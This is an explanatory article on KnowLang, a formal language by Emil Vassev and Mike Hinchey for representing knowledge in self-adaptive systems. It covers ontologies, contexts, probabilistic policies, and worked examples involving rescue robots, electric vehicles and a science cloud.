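# KnowLang, Emil Vassev and Mike Hinchey's language for representing knowledge in self-adaptive systems

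## What KnowLang is and how it organises a machine's knowledge

KnowLang is a formal language for writing down what a computer system needs to know to change its own behaviour while it runs. Engineers use it to describe a robot, vehicle or computer, the group it works in, its surroundings and the rules by which it should adapt. Emil Vassev and Mike Hinchey developed KnowLang at Lero, the Irish software research centre at the University of Limerick. *Requirements and Initial Model for KnowLang* (Vassev, Hinchey and colleagues, 2011) described what such a language would need, and *KnowLang* (Hinchey and Vassev, 2023) gave a formal model of the language in 58 definitions.

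Work on KnowLang began within ASCENS (Autonomic Service-Component Ensembles). The European Union funded this project from October 2010 to March 2015, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Autonomic Service-Component Ensembles*. Martin Wirsing of LMU Munich coordinated it, and his *Periodic Project Report for Months 25–36* (2013) lists fourteen partners, including Volkswagen. ASCENS used "service component" to mean a single autonomous unit, such as a robot, and "ensemble" to mean a group of such units working together. *Self-Awareness in Autonomic Systems*, a summary on the EU's research information service CORDIS, gives the project's aim as a theoretically well-founded method for building ensembles, with trials in robot swarms, cloud computing and electric mobility.

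### Knowledge for an open environment

A program that sorts parcels on a conveyor belt can hold everything it needs in its code, because its designers can list the cases in advance. The designers of a robot that carries items across a changing arena can't do this, because a route may close, a sensor may fail or another robot may leave the group, and there are too many combinations to write a branch of code for each. Vassev and Hinchey therefore give the robot knowledge, which in this literature just means descriptions of things like routes, sensors and other robots, stored as data in a form from which a program can draw conclusions at runtime.

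Vassev and colleagues treat awareness as the product of stored knowledge, reasoning and monitoring, and they distinguish two kinds. A self-aware system has detailed knowledge of its own parts, current states and capabilities, and of its ownership relations and physical connections with other systems nearby, such as a cable between two robots. A context-aware system can negotiate, communicate and interact with the systems around it, and can anticipate their states and changes.

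From this the 2011 authors derived four bodies of knowledge:

- the component: its configuration, resource use, services, goals and actions;
- the ensemble: its structure, communication links and system-level goals;
- the environment: external systems, objects and the properties of the place of operation;
- situations: particular circumstances that involve one or more components and perhaps the environment.

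Vassev and Hinchey planned a separate ontology (a structured description of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and their relations) for each body of knowledge in each of the three ASCENS cases. They planned twelve of these in all, under four general ones that all the cases would share. They also conceded that no ontology can be complete, because a finite set of symbols cannot describe everything about a real object. The system therefore has to work with gaps in its knowledge and use reasoning to fill some of them.

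### Three layers

In KnowLang, the knowledge base is all the knowledge given to a system. Formally, it is a triple, Kb = ⟨Kc, Op, Ip⟩. Kc is the knowledge corpus, which holds the descriptions. Op is the set of operators for querying and updating them. Ip is the set of inference primitives, the algorithms that derive new statements from old ones. The KnowLang Reasoner is the program meant to use all three at runtime. Vassev took the layered arrangement from ASSL, a specification language for autonomic systems he presented in his 2008 doctoral thesis at Concordia University in Montreal.

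The corpus is a triple, Kc = ⟨O, Cx, Lf⟩, made up of ontologies (O), contexts (Cx) and a logical framework (Lf). In the 2023 model, the four bodies of knowledge from 2011 are the four members of O.

### Concepts, objects and states

Engineers have to write the ontologies first, because everything else in the knowledge base uses their vocabulary. The main structure in an ontology is the concept tree. A concept is a kind of thing, such as Robot or Gripper. It has a set of properties and may also have functionalities (what it can do), states, parents and children. Each tree has one root, which connects it to concepts outside the tree. Hinchey and Vassev use "tree" loosely to include any directed acyclic graph, so a concept may have two parents but can't be its own ancestor.

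An object is an instance of a concept. For example, a particular marXbot, the small modular research robot on which ASCENS based its swarm case study, is an object of the concept Robot and inherits that concept's properties. A property's value can be another object with its own properties, such as the robot's gripper, so objects also form trees.

A relation connects exactly two items, which may be concepts, objects or predicates. For example, "Robot 3 carries crate 7" would be a relation named "carries". A relation without a name counts as an implication. Relations may also have probabilities, and such relations together form a Bayesian network, a graph in which the likelihood of one item depends on the items linked to it.

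A state is a true-or-false expression over the ontology. The robot's motion system might have the states "operational" and "non-operational", and a vehicle is in the state "moving" when its speed exceeds zero. KnowLang uses predicates for states that depend on many others. A predicate specifies the concepts involved, the states and the Boolean expression that must be true for those states to count as active. A hypothetical predicate could make the motion system's "operational" state active when every motor responds and no wheel is stuck.

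Hinchey and Vassev require the knowledge base to include eight kinds of concept, which they call explicit concepts: goals, errors, metrics, policies (the rule sets that drive adaptation), events, actions, situations and groups. Because every component describes its actions or situations under the same headings, one robot can pass knowledge to another and both will interpret it the same way.

### Facts, rules and constraints

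An ontology supplies categories and their members. The logical framework adds three kinds of assertions in the same vocabulary. The examples illustrate them for a robot that carries crates.

| Form | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | States something true in the ontology | The gripper can lift two kilograms |
| Rule | Ties a hypothesis to an action or a predicate | If the battery is low, go to the charger |
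| Constraint | Requires or forbids something | If the gripper is open, the robot must not be in the state "carrying" |

A rule makes something happen, whereas a constraint mostly serves to prevent contradictions in the knowledge base. Hinchey and Vassev also allow a constraint to block an action.

In their 2011 requirements, Vassev and colleagues wanted the ontologies to have open-world semantics, meaning that a statement the system can neither prove nor disprove counts as unknown rather than false. A robot at a junction, for example, could not conclude that the left-hand route is clear just because its knowledge base contains nothing about an obstacle there.

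### Contexts and ambient trees

In *Modeling Self-adaptation* (Vassev, 2018), the Reasoner runs in a loop and re-evaluates every state on each pass, so a larger ontology means more work each time. To limit this work, KnowLang uses contexts, which are filters that keep only the part of an ontology relevant to what the system is doing. Contexts work through ambient trees, which are concept trees with a cut-off level marked on them. *Efficient Reasoning with Ambient Trees for Space Exploration* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2013) describes the mechanism for unmanned spacecraft.

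1. Engineers pick the ambient concepts in each concept tree, that is, the concepts below which detail does not matter in this context. They also specify one or more context states, any of which is enough to show that the context is present. A message-receiving context, for instance, is present when the spacecraft is receiving signals from Earth.
2. At runtime a first function evaluates the system's current state with the help of the predicates and returns the current context.
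3. A second function applies that context to the ontology O. It hides every descendant of an ambient concept and returns a smaller ontology, O<sub>X</sub>.
4. The system reasons over O<sub>X</sub>. The removal is temporary, so the hidden concepts are available again when the context changes.

A context can also change what a concept means. Mars may be a natural body with gravity and a spin, or an exploration target that the spacecraft needs to know about in great detail. KnowLang handles this with meta-concepts, which sit above the root of a concept tree and give it different interpretations in different contexts.

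The standard example in the KnowLang papers is a robot's wheel, which can be a thing in its own right or just part of the motion system. The tree of twelve concepts here is invented to illustrate this. The links in a concept tree mean "is a kind of", so "Motion System" has to stand for any part of the drive.

```
Robot Part
    Motion System
        Wheel
            Driven Wheel
            Castor Wheel
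        Motor
            Drive Motor
            Steering Motor
    Gripper
    Sensor
        Light Sensor
        Distance Scanner
```

Suppose the robot is planning a delivery. It needs to know whether it can move, but it doesn't need to distinguish a drive motor from a steering motor. The engineers therefore make Motion System an ambient concept in the delivery context. This hides the two general concepts Wheel and Motor and the four beneath them, leaving six of the twelve concepts. A procedure that compared concepts in pairs would compare 15 pairs instead of 66. Making Sensor ambient as well would leave four concepts. In a repair context, the engineers would keep the whole drive visible and make only Sensor ambient, which would leave ten.

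The filter clearly saves work in theory, but Vassev and Hinchey give no timings to support their claim that it makes reasoning faster. It also means that if a motor overheats during a delivery, the concept that would record this is hidden. The state of the whole motion system should reflect the fault, but that state depends on the motors, and neither the 2013 paper nor the 2023 account explains how the Reasoner evaluates it while they are hidden. The 2023 definition of a context also omits the context states, although the system needs them, or something like them, to tell which filter to apply.

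### ASK, TELL and three logics

The rest of the system retrieves knowledge from the knowledge base with the ASK family of operators and updates it with the TELL family. The 2011 requirements describe the knowledge base as a black box with these two methods as its interface. *Requirements Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems with ARE and KnowLang* (Vassev, 2015) describes the Reasoner as a component of the host system like any other, except that it works only on the symbols in the knowledge base. A robot's control program might use TELL to record that its battery level has changed, then ASK whether the robot is still operational. On demand, the Reasoner can also return a chain of actions for the system to carry out.

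Either operator may trigger inference. Vassev and Hinchey (2011), in *Towards a Formal Language for Knowledge Representation in Autonomic Service-Component Ensembles*, reject storing every conclusion, because the knowledge base would fill with redundant and eventually inconsistent statements. They propose limiting inference to one level, so that the system may draw conclusions from the knowledge it holds explicitly but not from its own earlier conclusions. This also prevents circular inference, in which two statements are each inferred from the other, but it rules out longer chains of reasoning, even sound ones.

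The inference primitives draw on three logics. One is first-order logic, which deals with individuals and with words like "all" and "some". It covers deduction (robots can move, marXbot is a robot, so marXbot can move) and, in Vassev and Hinchey's scheme, induction, where a system concludes that robots have grippers because every robot it has encountered had them. Another is description logic, a narrower family built for reasoning about categories. It is used to place one concept under another, assign an object to a category and recognise objects in the environment.

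First-order probabilistic logic adds degrees of likelihood, and Vassev and Hinchey's treatment of abduction shows why they wanted it. Abduction infers a probable explanation from a fact. In their example, a robot pulled the object and marXbot has a gripper, so marXbot pulled the object. Any other robot with a gripper would explain the fact equally well. In May 2011 they classed abduction under ordinary first-order logic, but by October they had moved it to the probabilistic logic, where the system can rank rival explanations and choose the most likely one.

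In the October paper, Vassev and Hinchey acknowledge a trade-off between the other two logics. A search for a proof in first-order logic will eventually succeed if the conclusion follows from the premises, but it may never end if the conclusion does not follow. The designers of description logics gave up expressive power to guarantee an answer. Vassev and Hinchey planned to run several inference engines and fuse their results, but they list that fusion as a research challenge and give no procedure for it.

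### From sensors and code to symbols

A sensor produces numbers, and a state such as "battery low" is a symbol. KnowLang bridges the two with metrics. Hinchey and Vassev assume that each sensor already has a software driver. The driver reads the raw signal and turns it into a program variable, and a metric then labels that variable with a symbol the Reasoner can use. A metric concept represents a class of sensors, and an object of that concept represents one physical device. There are four types:

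- RESOURCE, for things like capacity;
- QUALITY, for things like performance and response time;
- ENVIRONMENT, for the qualities and resources of the surroundings;
- ENSEMBLE, for measures of the whole group, which may combine several RESOURCE and QUALITY metrics.

The engineer still has to decide where "low" begins, and does so in the expression that defines the state.

Links to program code work in a similar way. Any concept or object can have an IMPL property that points to its counterpart in the software. Hinchey and Vassev give the example `IMPL{Sensors.LightSensor.getSourceAngle()}`, which refers to a routine for finding the direction of a light source. The link is essential for actions because KnowLang only describes them, with optional preconditions, postconditions, parameters, output and possible errors, while the routine that turns the wheels is ordinary code. An IMPL property is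 only a reference, so if a programmer changes the routine but not the postcondition, the knowledge base will describe an action that the robot no longer performs.

### Does explicit knowledge make the system too slow?

Many working developers doubt that representing knowledge this way is worth the trouble, an objection that Vassev, Hinchey and Gaudin (2012) address in *Knowledge Representation for Self-Adaptive Behavior*. A system that looks up facts and reasons over them before each decision can be much slower than one that simply acts, so developers may ask why they shouldn't "compile out" the knowledge by turning all of it into ordinary procedures beforehand.

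Vassev and colleagues accept that compiled procedures are faster, but reply that they suffice only for a fixed set of tasks. In an unpredictable environment, designers cannot determine all the tasks in advance, so the system has to work out missing answers at runtime. This is a good reason to include some explicit knowledge, but it does not show how much is needed or whether a robot can tolerate the delay, and the 2012 paper offers no measurements on either question. In practice the choice is less stark than the objection suggests, because Hinchey and Vassev expect developers to leave much of what they know beforehand in the code and use KnowLang for the rest.

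### What changed between 2011 and 2023

In May 2011 KnowLang had no contexts, and Vassev and Hinchey were still considering second-order logic, which can make statements about properties as well as individuals. They wanted to express statements such as "these two components have at least one property in common", or ∃P (P(sc₁) ∧ P(sc₂)). By October they had settled on the three logics above and added contexts and ambient trees. The three layers, the four bodies of knowledge, and ASK and TELL have remained since, so most of the later changes concern what an ontology may contain.

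| | October 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit concepts | Policies, events, actions, situations, groups | The same five, plus goals, errors and metrics |
| Relations | Between two concepts or two objects | Also between an object and a concept, with an optional probability |
| Predicates | No separate construct | Part of the ontology |
| State | A change that has occurred, such as an updated property or an event | A true-or-false expression over the ontology |

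The new definition of a state is probably the most important change. In the October 2011 design, a state was tied to a TELL operation that had updated a property or recorded an event. In the 2023 model, those updates move the system from one state to another, and a state is a condition that the Reasoner can test at any moment. Goals and situations both depend on states, so they became testable too. Predicates appeared in the 2012 model.

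The 2011 papers provide for inter-ontology operators, which would merge two ontologies or map the terms of one onto another. Two robots with different vocabularies, for example, would need such operators. In 2023, Hinchey and Vassev described them as still under development.

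## How a robot choosing between two routes changes its behaviour

In KnowLang, a system adapts by changing which policy it applies in a given situation. Vassev and colleagues illustrated this in 2012 with a marXbot that carries items from point A to point B by either of two routes. The robot prefers route one at first because it is shorter, but starts to prefer route two if obstacles keep blocking route one.

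Vassev and colleagues call the example a proof of concept, but the robot is hypothetical, and they report no runs on a real robot or in a simulator. Hinchey and Vassev repeated the example in 2023, again without results, so it is best read as an explanation of the design.

### Goals, situations, relations and policies

The formal definitions build on states, the true-or-false expressions over the ontology. In the 2023 model they take the following form, with square brackets around the optional parts:

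```
Goal        g  := ⟨⇒ s′⟩ | ⟨s ⇒ s′⟩
Situation   si := ⟨s, A←_si, [E←_si], A_si⟩
Relation    r  := ⟨si, [rn], [Z], π⟩
Policy      π  := ⟨g, Si_π, [R_π], N_π, A_π, map(N_π, A_π, [Z])⟩
```

A goal g is a desired move to a state s′, and it has two forms. The first allows any starting state. The second specifies a departing state s, so the system achieves the goal only if it starts from s.

A situation si consists of a state s, the actions A←_si and events E←_si that led to the situation, and the actions A_si possible from it. In the first situation in the example, si₁, the robot is at A and loaded. The actions that led to it might include gripping a crate, and the possible actions might include driving off along either route.

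The 2023 definition treats the past actions as a subset of A, the set of all actions. A set doesn't record order or repetition, so "left, left, right" and "right, left" give the same set. Vassev and Hinchey's *Stability Analysis for Adaptive Behavior* (2018) had used finite sequences, which suit a history better.

A relation r links a situation to a policy π. It may have a name, rn, and a probability, Z, which is the system's degree of belief that the situation calls for that policy. Relations can link one situation to several policies and several situations to one policy. The system itself may add situations to a policy's list or remove them.

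The policy connects all the other elements. The table sets out the route-one policy, π₁. The situation and the value 0.9 come from the 2012 paper, but the goal, condition and actions are invented to complete the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the route-one policy |
|---|---|---|
| g | The goal the policy serves | Move from "at A, loaded" to "at B, loaded" |
| Si_π | Situations that may trigger the policy | si₁ |
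| R_π | Relations between those situations and the policy | r(si₁, π₁), with a starting belief of 0.9 |
| N_π | Conditions to check before acting | The battery is not low |
| A_π | Actions available to the policy | Drive along route one |
| map | Which conditions lead to which actions, with an optional probability Z | If the battery is not low, drive along route one |

Every goal needs at least one policy, and several policies may share a goal, as the two route policies do. According to Hinchey and Vassev, a policy is feasible in a situation only if its goal departs from the state that defines the situation. A robot stuck halfway along route one therefore can't directly apply a policy whose goal departs from A.

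### From a situation to an action

Hinchey and Vassev write the chain from situation to action as Si_π →[R_π] π → N_π →[Z] A_π. Situations trigger a policy through the relations, the policy calls for a check of its conditions, and the conditions lead to actions. On a trip when route one is blocked, the robot would go through the chain twice:

1. The Reasoner finds that the robot is at A and loaded, so si₁ holds.
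2. Two relations lead from si₁. The one to π₁ ("go to B via route one") has a belief of 0.9, and the one to π₃ ("go to B via route two") has 0.1. The Reasoner picks π₁.
3. It checks the conditions of π₁ and looks up the matching actions, and the robot sets off.
4. The robot meets an obstacle. Its distance scanner has a range of only 1.5 metres, so it may already be well along the route. A second situation, si₂ ("route one is blocked"), now holds.
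5. This situation triggers π₂, which takes the robot back to A and then applies π₃.

A situation triggers a policy, while the conditions, which are often more general, determine what the policy does. If the battery were low in step 3, π₁ would still be the chosen policy but would specify no action. The definitions don't specify whether the Reasoner would then try the next policy.

### How the beliefs change

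After the trip, the failure of π₁ lowers the belief in its relation to si₁, and the success of π₃ raises the belief in its own. Vassev and colleagues give beliefs for three stages:

| Stage | Route one, r(si₁, π₁) | Route two, r(si₁, π₃) | Turn back, r(si₂, π₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After route one proves blocked | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| After route one stays blocked | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

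At the third stage, the belief in route two is higher, so the robot takes it first. Oddly, the belief in the policy of turning back, shown in the last column, never rises, even though the policy works on every blocked trip.

The 2012 paper gives neither a formula for these changes nor the number of trips between the second and third stages. One possible rule, included here only as an illustration, is that each failure moves a ninth of the current belief in route one to route two. After n failures, the belief in route one is 0.9 × (8/9)ⁿ. Another rule would subtract 0.1 from the belief in route one after each failure.

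| Failures on route one | Belief if each removes a ninth | Belief if each removes 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.632 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.562 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.4 |

Both rules reproduce the published first step. Under the first rule, route two moves ahead by about a thousandth after five failures. Under the second, the routes tie after four failures, and the published value of 0.4 appears after five.

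Vassev and colleagues also write that a history of past actions should let the system compute each action's probability of success, which suggests a third rule. Suppose the initial 0.9 stands for nine successes in ten trips. The belief in route one would then fall below 0.5 after nine failures. If 0.9 stood for 90 successes in 100 trips, it would take 81 failures. Depending on the rule, the robot adapts within a morning or keeps driving into the same obstacle for weeks, so an engineer would have to choose the rule before building the system.

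### Probabilities at two levels

The two-route example uses probabilities only between situations and policies, but KnowLang also allows them inside a policy, between conditions and actions. Bicocchi, Vassev and colleagues, in *Reasoning on Data Streams* (2015), give the example of a surveillance drone that looks for areas of interest. Its search policy has two mappings with the same condition, that the drone can stay in the air longer than it needs to fly back to base. One mapping has the drone explore in a line, with a probability of 0.6, and the other in a spiral, with a probability of 0.4. If the line search fails to achieve the goal, the probability of the spiral rises, and the drone may use it the next time it applies the policy.

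In 2015 Vassev specified that the Reasoner records executed actions and recomputes the probabilities at both levels after any of the actions involved runs. He calls this reinforcement learning, which means learning from the results of one's own actions. Engineers can leave out a relation's probability if they expect it to stay the same.

The system updates both levels from one result, but that result may not show which level caused a failure. If the drone's line search fails, the fault may lie with the line search or with the decision to search at all. Lowering both numbers could make the system abandon a policy whose second option would have worked, while lowering only the inner number could keep it trying variations of a bad plan. The papers say that both levels change but not how to divide responsibility for a failure between them.

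Vassev reported a simulated test of this kind of updating in 2018. Testers used a command line to tell the Reasoner that a car with a flat tyre was approaching a crosswalk. The policy offered the same three actions in different orders. The order with the highest initial probability, 0.5, was to deny speeding, turn the steering wheel right and stop the car. After feedback on the results, the Reasoner ranked turning right, stopping and then denying speeding highest, although that order had started at 0.2. The test is evidence that updating can reverse a ranking in the software, but it is weaker evidence that the system finds the safest behaviour. The feedback came from the testers rather than from a car on a road, and Vassev gives neither the number of rounds nor the intermediate probabilities.

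### Why the numbers work as a ranking

In the worked examples, the system always starts with the option that has the higher number, although Vassev and Hinchey define a policy as conditions leading to actions "with some degree of probability". Their *Modeling Swarm Robotics with KnowLang* (2015) likewise describes the probabilities on relations as a way for the Reasoner to choose the most probable pair of situation and policy. A robot with beliefs of 0.9 in route one and 0.1 in route two would therefore start with route one every time until the next update, rather than on nine trips out of ten. It would behave exactly the same with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.49. The size of the gap affects only how much bad experience it takes to change the order.

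Ranking makes the robot predictable, but it also means that the robot tries an alternative only when its first choice fails. This works well while route one is blocked, because π₂ sends the robot along route two after each failure and so gives it experience of both routes. After the switch, however, the robot has no reason to check route one, so it could keep taking the longer route indefinitely even if someone clears the shorter one. Vassev and colleagues allow for a switch back if route two becomes blocked or the robot receives a message that route one is clear, but the robot controls neither event.

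Designers of learning systems often deal with this by making the system try a lower-ranked option now and then. A robot that took its second choice on one trip in twenty would eventually find that route one had reopened, though it would waste some trips while the route was still blocked. KnowLang's published examples include no such step. Long success also delays later changes, because a robot that has used route two for months may have a belief of 0.99 in it and would need many failures to give it up. Any such switch also complicates verification, since the robot may settle on behaviour different from what engineers checked before deployment.

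### Letting the system generate its own actions

Instead of listing the actions in a mapping, an engineer can use the operator GENERATE_NEXT_ACTIONS, which lets the Reasoner put together a sequence itself. In one of Vassev's 2015 cloud policies, the operator has a probability of 0.1, alongside two fixed actions with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If the probabilities work as a ranking, the operator will not run in that policy until the probabilities of both fixed actions have dropped below its own.

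The operator relies on the KnowLang Reward Function, which gives each possible action a number based on the states it could lead to, the current state and the goals. The function estimates how likely each next state is using past experience and discrete-time Markov chains, which move between states in steps, with the probability of the next state depending only on the present one. For instance, if route one had been clear on two of the last ten trips, the estimated chance of getting from A to B that way might be 0.2.

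Vassev describes the choice of a sequence in three steps. The Reasoner calculates the average cumulative reward, learns a value for each mapping relative to that average, and uses Bellman's principle to produce the best sequence. He prints no equation, but the description resembles a standard method called average-reward reinforcement learning, in which the value V of a state s satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) − ρ + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

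R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, ρ is the average reward per step, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum covers all possible next states. Bellman's principle is that whatever remains of an optimal sequence after its first step is also optimal. The system can therefore judge an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, without listing every complete sequence.

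This means the operator can choose a plan with a poor first step. Suppose a loaded robot with a weak battery can drive off at once for a reward of 2, after which it runs out of power and loses 5, for a total of −3. Or it can recharge first, for a reward of −1, and then reach B for a reward of 8, for a total of 7. Both plans have two steps, so subtracting the average from each step does not change which plan ranks higher. The operator would choose to recharge, although driving off has the better immediate reward. These rewards are invented, and Hinchey and Vassev don't explain how engineers should set real ones.

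The operator selects only from actions the engineers have defined. It can combine driving and recharging in a new order, but a robot without a routine for pushing obstacles can't invent one. Markov chains are also a poor match for KnowLang's situations, which include the actions that led to them. A robot that has just returned from a blocked route and one that has just picked up its load may both be "at A, loaded", and the chain would represent them as the same state unless the engineers included the difference in the state's definition. Hinchey and Vassev say that the Reasoner implements the reward function, but they report no test of it and list further development of the Reasoner as future work.

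### Whether the relations form a Bayesian network

Hinchey and Vassev's definitions contain too little to support their claim that relations with probabilities form a Bayesian network. In a Bayesian network, each node is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, and arrows connect the nodes without forming a loop. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. Each node needs a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. Each row gives the probabilities of the node's own values, which must add up to 1. Together, the tables determine the probability of any combination of values for all the nodes: P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

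KnowLang's relations provide some of this. They have a direction, and the two beliefs attached to si₁ always add up to 1, so these beliefs could be one row of a table for a variable "chosen policy". But the only belief attached to si₂ is 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is unassigned. In Vassev's cloud case, one situation has relations to two policies with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which also add up to 0.9. The definition of a relation also does not rule out loops.

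Treating each policy as its own yes-or-no variable would remove the need for these numbers to add up to 1, but a policy with two possible triggering situations would then need four probabilities: one for both situations, one for each alone and one for neither. KnowLang's two relations supply only two. A standard shortcut called noisy-OR can fill in the rest by treating the situations as independent causes, so that beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Hinchey and Vassev's model does not include noisy-OR or any other rule for combining relations.

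The 0.9 for route one starts as a designer's preference rather than a measured chance of success. Vassev and colleagues set it higher because the route is shorter, and it then moves towards a record of results. It can't be the chance that the robot chooses route one, because a robot that always follows the higher number chooses that route every time. This is a reasonable way to rank policies, and engineers could build a Bayesian network around it by defining the variables and completing the probability tables. The robot could then also reason from effects to causes, for example by using a late arrival at B to estimate how likely it is that route one was blocked. The worked examples use the probabilities only to choose what to do next.

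## Rescue robots, electric vehicles and science clouds specified in KnowLang

A rescue swarm or a computing cloud has many goals, unlike the two-route robot, which has one job and three policies. Each goal can fail in several ways, and the system's engineers have to decide which failures need a policy. For all three ASCENS cases, Vassev and Hinchey made these decisions with a method called Autonomy Requirements Engineering (ARE) and then wrote the results in KnowLang.

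### From goals to self-* objectives

Lero developed ARE in a joint project with the European Space Agency. The method covers only what a system needs to adapt, so engineers collect the ordinary requirements by other means. Its central notion is the self-* objective, an additional goal that a system adopts when something threatens one of its ordinary goals. The asterisk stands for words such as "healing" and "optimizing".

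A robot moving victims to safety may adopt the objective of avoiding radiation zones when it finds one in its way. A self-* objective keeps the targets of the goal it assists, so the robot still carries out the rescue but takes a different path.

Vassev gives the fullest account of the method in his January 2015 paper. It has four steps:

1. Engineers draw a goals model, which records who pursues each goal, what the goal affects and how the goals depend on one another. One way to find goals is to list the problems with the present system and negate them. Asking "how?" about a goal then produces more specific goals, and asking "why?" produces more general ones.
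2. They go through each goal with a checklist called the generic autonomy requirements model. This gives them the self-* objectives, along with the knowledge, monitoring and qualities such as robustness that the system needs to pursue them. They also look at constraints in the surroundings, since a speed limit or a patch of debris may stand between the system and its goal.
3. They pair each self-* objective with a scenario, a plain-language description of the conditions and the actions to take. Vassev calls the pair a requirements chunk.
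4. They write the objective in KnowLang as a goal and its policies. The scenario suggests which situations should trigger them.

ARE stops at what the system should do, so programmers still have to write any missing actions.

Some requirements, such as "robust to communication latency", have no clear point at which the system has met them. Vassev treats these as soft goals, for which engineers set an acceptable degree of satisfaction, which they may express as a probability.

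ARE also helped the team keep unnecessary detail out of its KnowLang models. Wirsing reported in November 2013 that earlier models had contained such detail and that it could overwhelm the reasoning. Because ARE starts from self-* objectives, the team could decide whether a concept belonged in the model by checking whether any adaptation depended on it. Wirsing calls the resulting models very efficient but gives no figures for their size or speed.

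### Protecting victims in a rescue swarm

In the robot case, a disaster has trapped victims in an arena, and a team of marXbots has to bring as many as possible back alive to a deployment area. Debris blocks some routes, but the robots can move it. Part of the arena is radioactive, which makes a robot's sensors noisier after short exposure and eventually disables the robot if exposure is long. The robots can build protective walls from the debris. They have limited energy, and each victim has a different injury.

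Vassev and Hinchey specified the rescue-robot case in their 2015 swarm paper. The main goals include rescuing victims, protecting them against radiation and moving them away. These goals sit above self-* objectives, such as clearing debris and avoiding radiation zones, and supporting goals, such as exploring the arena and finding a victim.

The policy they print in full is `ProtectVictimAgainstRadiation`. Its goal is to move a victim from the state "under radiation" to the state "radiation safe", and the situation `VictimNeedsHelp` triggers it. The policy has four mappings from conditions to actions. With the long path names removed, one of them looks like this:

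```
MAPPING {
  CONDITIONS  { IsOperational AND HasDebrisNearby
                AND victimMass > liftCapacity }
  DO_ACTIONS  { dragVictimAway }
  PROBABILITY { 0.6 }
}
```

The other three differ in the weight of the victim, the need for debris and the action:

| Victim's weight | Other conditions | Preferred action | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the robot can lift | Robot operational, debris nearby | Drag the victim away (0.6) | Build a wall (0.4) |
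| No more than the robot can lift | Robot operational | Carry the victim (0.6) | Drag the victim away (0.4) |

If dragging fails to make a heavy victim safe, the robot may build a wall the next time. A wall would achieve this policy's goal, but the victim would still be in the arena, so the robot would need another policy to complete the rescue.

The conditions leave some gaps. Both mappings for heavy victims require debris nearby, although a robot needs debris to build a wall but not to drag someone. A heavy victim on clear ground therefore matches no mapping, so the policy specifies no action. The robot's description also includes a dragging capacity, but none of the conditions use it, so the robot would try to drag a victim of any weight.

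Vassev and Hinchey note that several marXbots can move a heavy object together, which would be an obvious way to help someone too heavy for one robot. However, the printed policy only includes actions for a single robot, so it shows how one robot adapts but not how several coordinate as a swarm.

### Rerouting an electric vehicle

In the vehicle case, electric cars follow their drivers' schedules and compete for roads, parking spaces and charging stations. Hinchey and Vassev describe it in their 2023 paper with an example covering Wolfsburg, Gifhorn, Braunschweig and Hannover in Germany. A journey typically has three alternative routes and three driving styles, which gives at most nine variants.

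The planner in each car finds a set of good options for its driver, and a central process chooses among all the drivers' options to spread the load. A driver with many good options is more cooperative in this scheme, because the central process has more room to accommodate other drivers.

Hinchey and Vassev list five levels of adaptation:

1. The vehicle computes a set of alternative routes to its destination.
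2. It chooses the best of them, watches the traffic and returns to level 1 if conditions change. This may require central planning for the whole group.
3. Near the destination, the vehicle computes a set of suitable car parks.
4. A central planner picks one of these, balancing the load across all the car parks.
5. The vehicle reserves a space. Both the vehicle and the car park then monitor the situation and start a new cycle if necessary.

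The "levels" are really stages of a trip, so level 5 is no more sophisticated than level 1.

The printed policy, `ReduceRouteTraffic`, belongs to the first two levels. Heavy traffic on the current road triggers it, and its goal is to get the route from high traffic to low traffic. What the car does depends on where it is:

| Position | Action | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| On the route | Take an alternative road | 0.7 |
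| On the route | Recompute the roads, then take an alternative | 0.3 |
| At the start | Recompute the roads, then take an alternative | None given |

A car already under way therefore tries one of its stored alternatives first. A car that hasn't left yet always recomputes, presumably because its stored alternatives may be out of date and it loses little by waiting.

The triggering situation lists only one possible action, taking an alternative road, but the policy also uses recomputation. The formal model doesn't specify whether a policy may use actions that its situation doesn't list. If it may not, two of the three mappings could never run.

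Another problem is that the policy covers only the car's own road. If a hundred drivers leave a jam for the same side road, the jam moves there. Hinchey and Vassev describe a central route-selection process that should prevent this, but none of the policy's conditions or actions involve it. They also publish no policy for parking, where the central planner has its clearest role.

### Relieving an overloaded computer in a science cloud

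The cloud case best illustrates ARE because Vassev's January 2015 paper covers it from the general goals to the code. The robot and vehicle papers omit the derivation of their self-* objectives.

In a science cloud, universities and individuals contribute notebooks, desktops, servers or virtual machines to a shared pool. Each machine usually runs one instance of the Science Cloud Platform, and each instance is a service component in the ASCENS sense. Several instances form an ensemble to run one application and keep it running if a machine fails or its owner withdraws it.

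Vassev's goals model has four levels, from "Provide Resources" at the top to supporting goals such as forming an ensemble. He derives nine self-* objectives from the checklist. For example, the remaining instances take over the applications of a failed instance, and idle instances shut down to save energy. He derives four more objectives from service-level agreements, which may set the number of instances, the communication delay, or the processing power or memory that an application may use. For example, an instance should slow down an application that uses more than its permitted share of the processor.

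The objective called `Self-Optimizing_1` deals with an instance that has reached its capacity. In the accompanying scenario, the instance detects consistently high processor or memory use and asks another instance in its ensemble to take over some of the work. Vassev turns the processor part of this into KnowLang as follows:

- **State:** `OverloadedCPU` is true when processor use exceeds 95%.
- **Situation:** `HighCPUUsage` holds when that state is true.
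- **Goal:** the instance should move from `OverloadedCPU` to a state in which it has transferred an application and its processor is no longer overloaded.
- **Policy:** `ReduceCPUOverhead` applies if the instance is running an application. It opens a connection, transfers the application and closes the connection.

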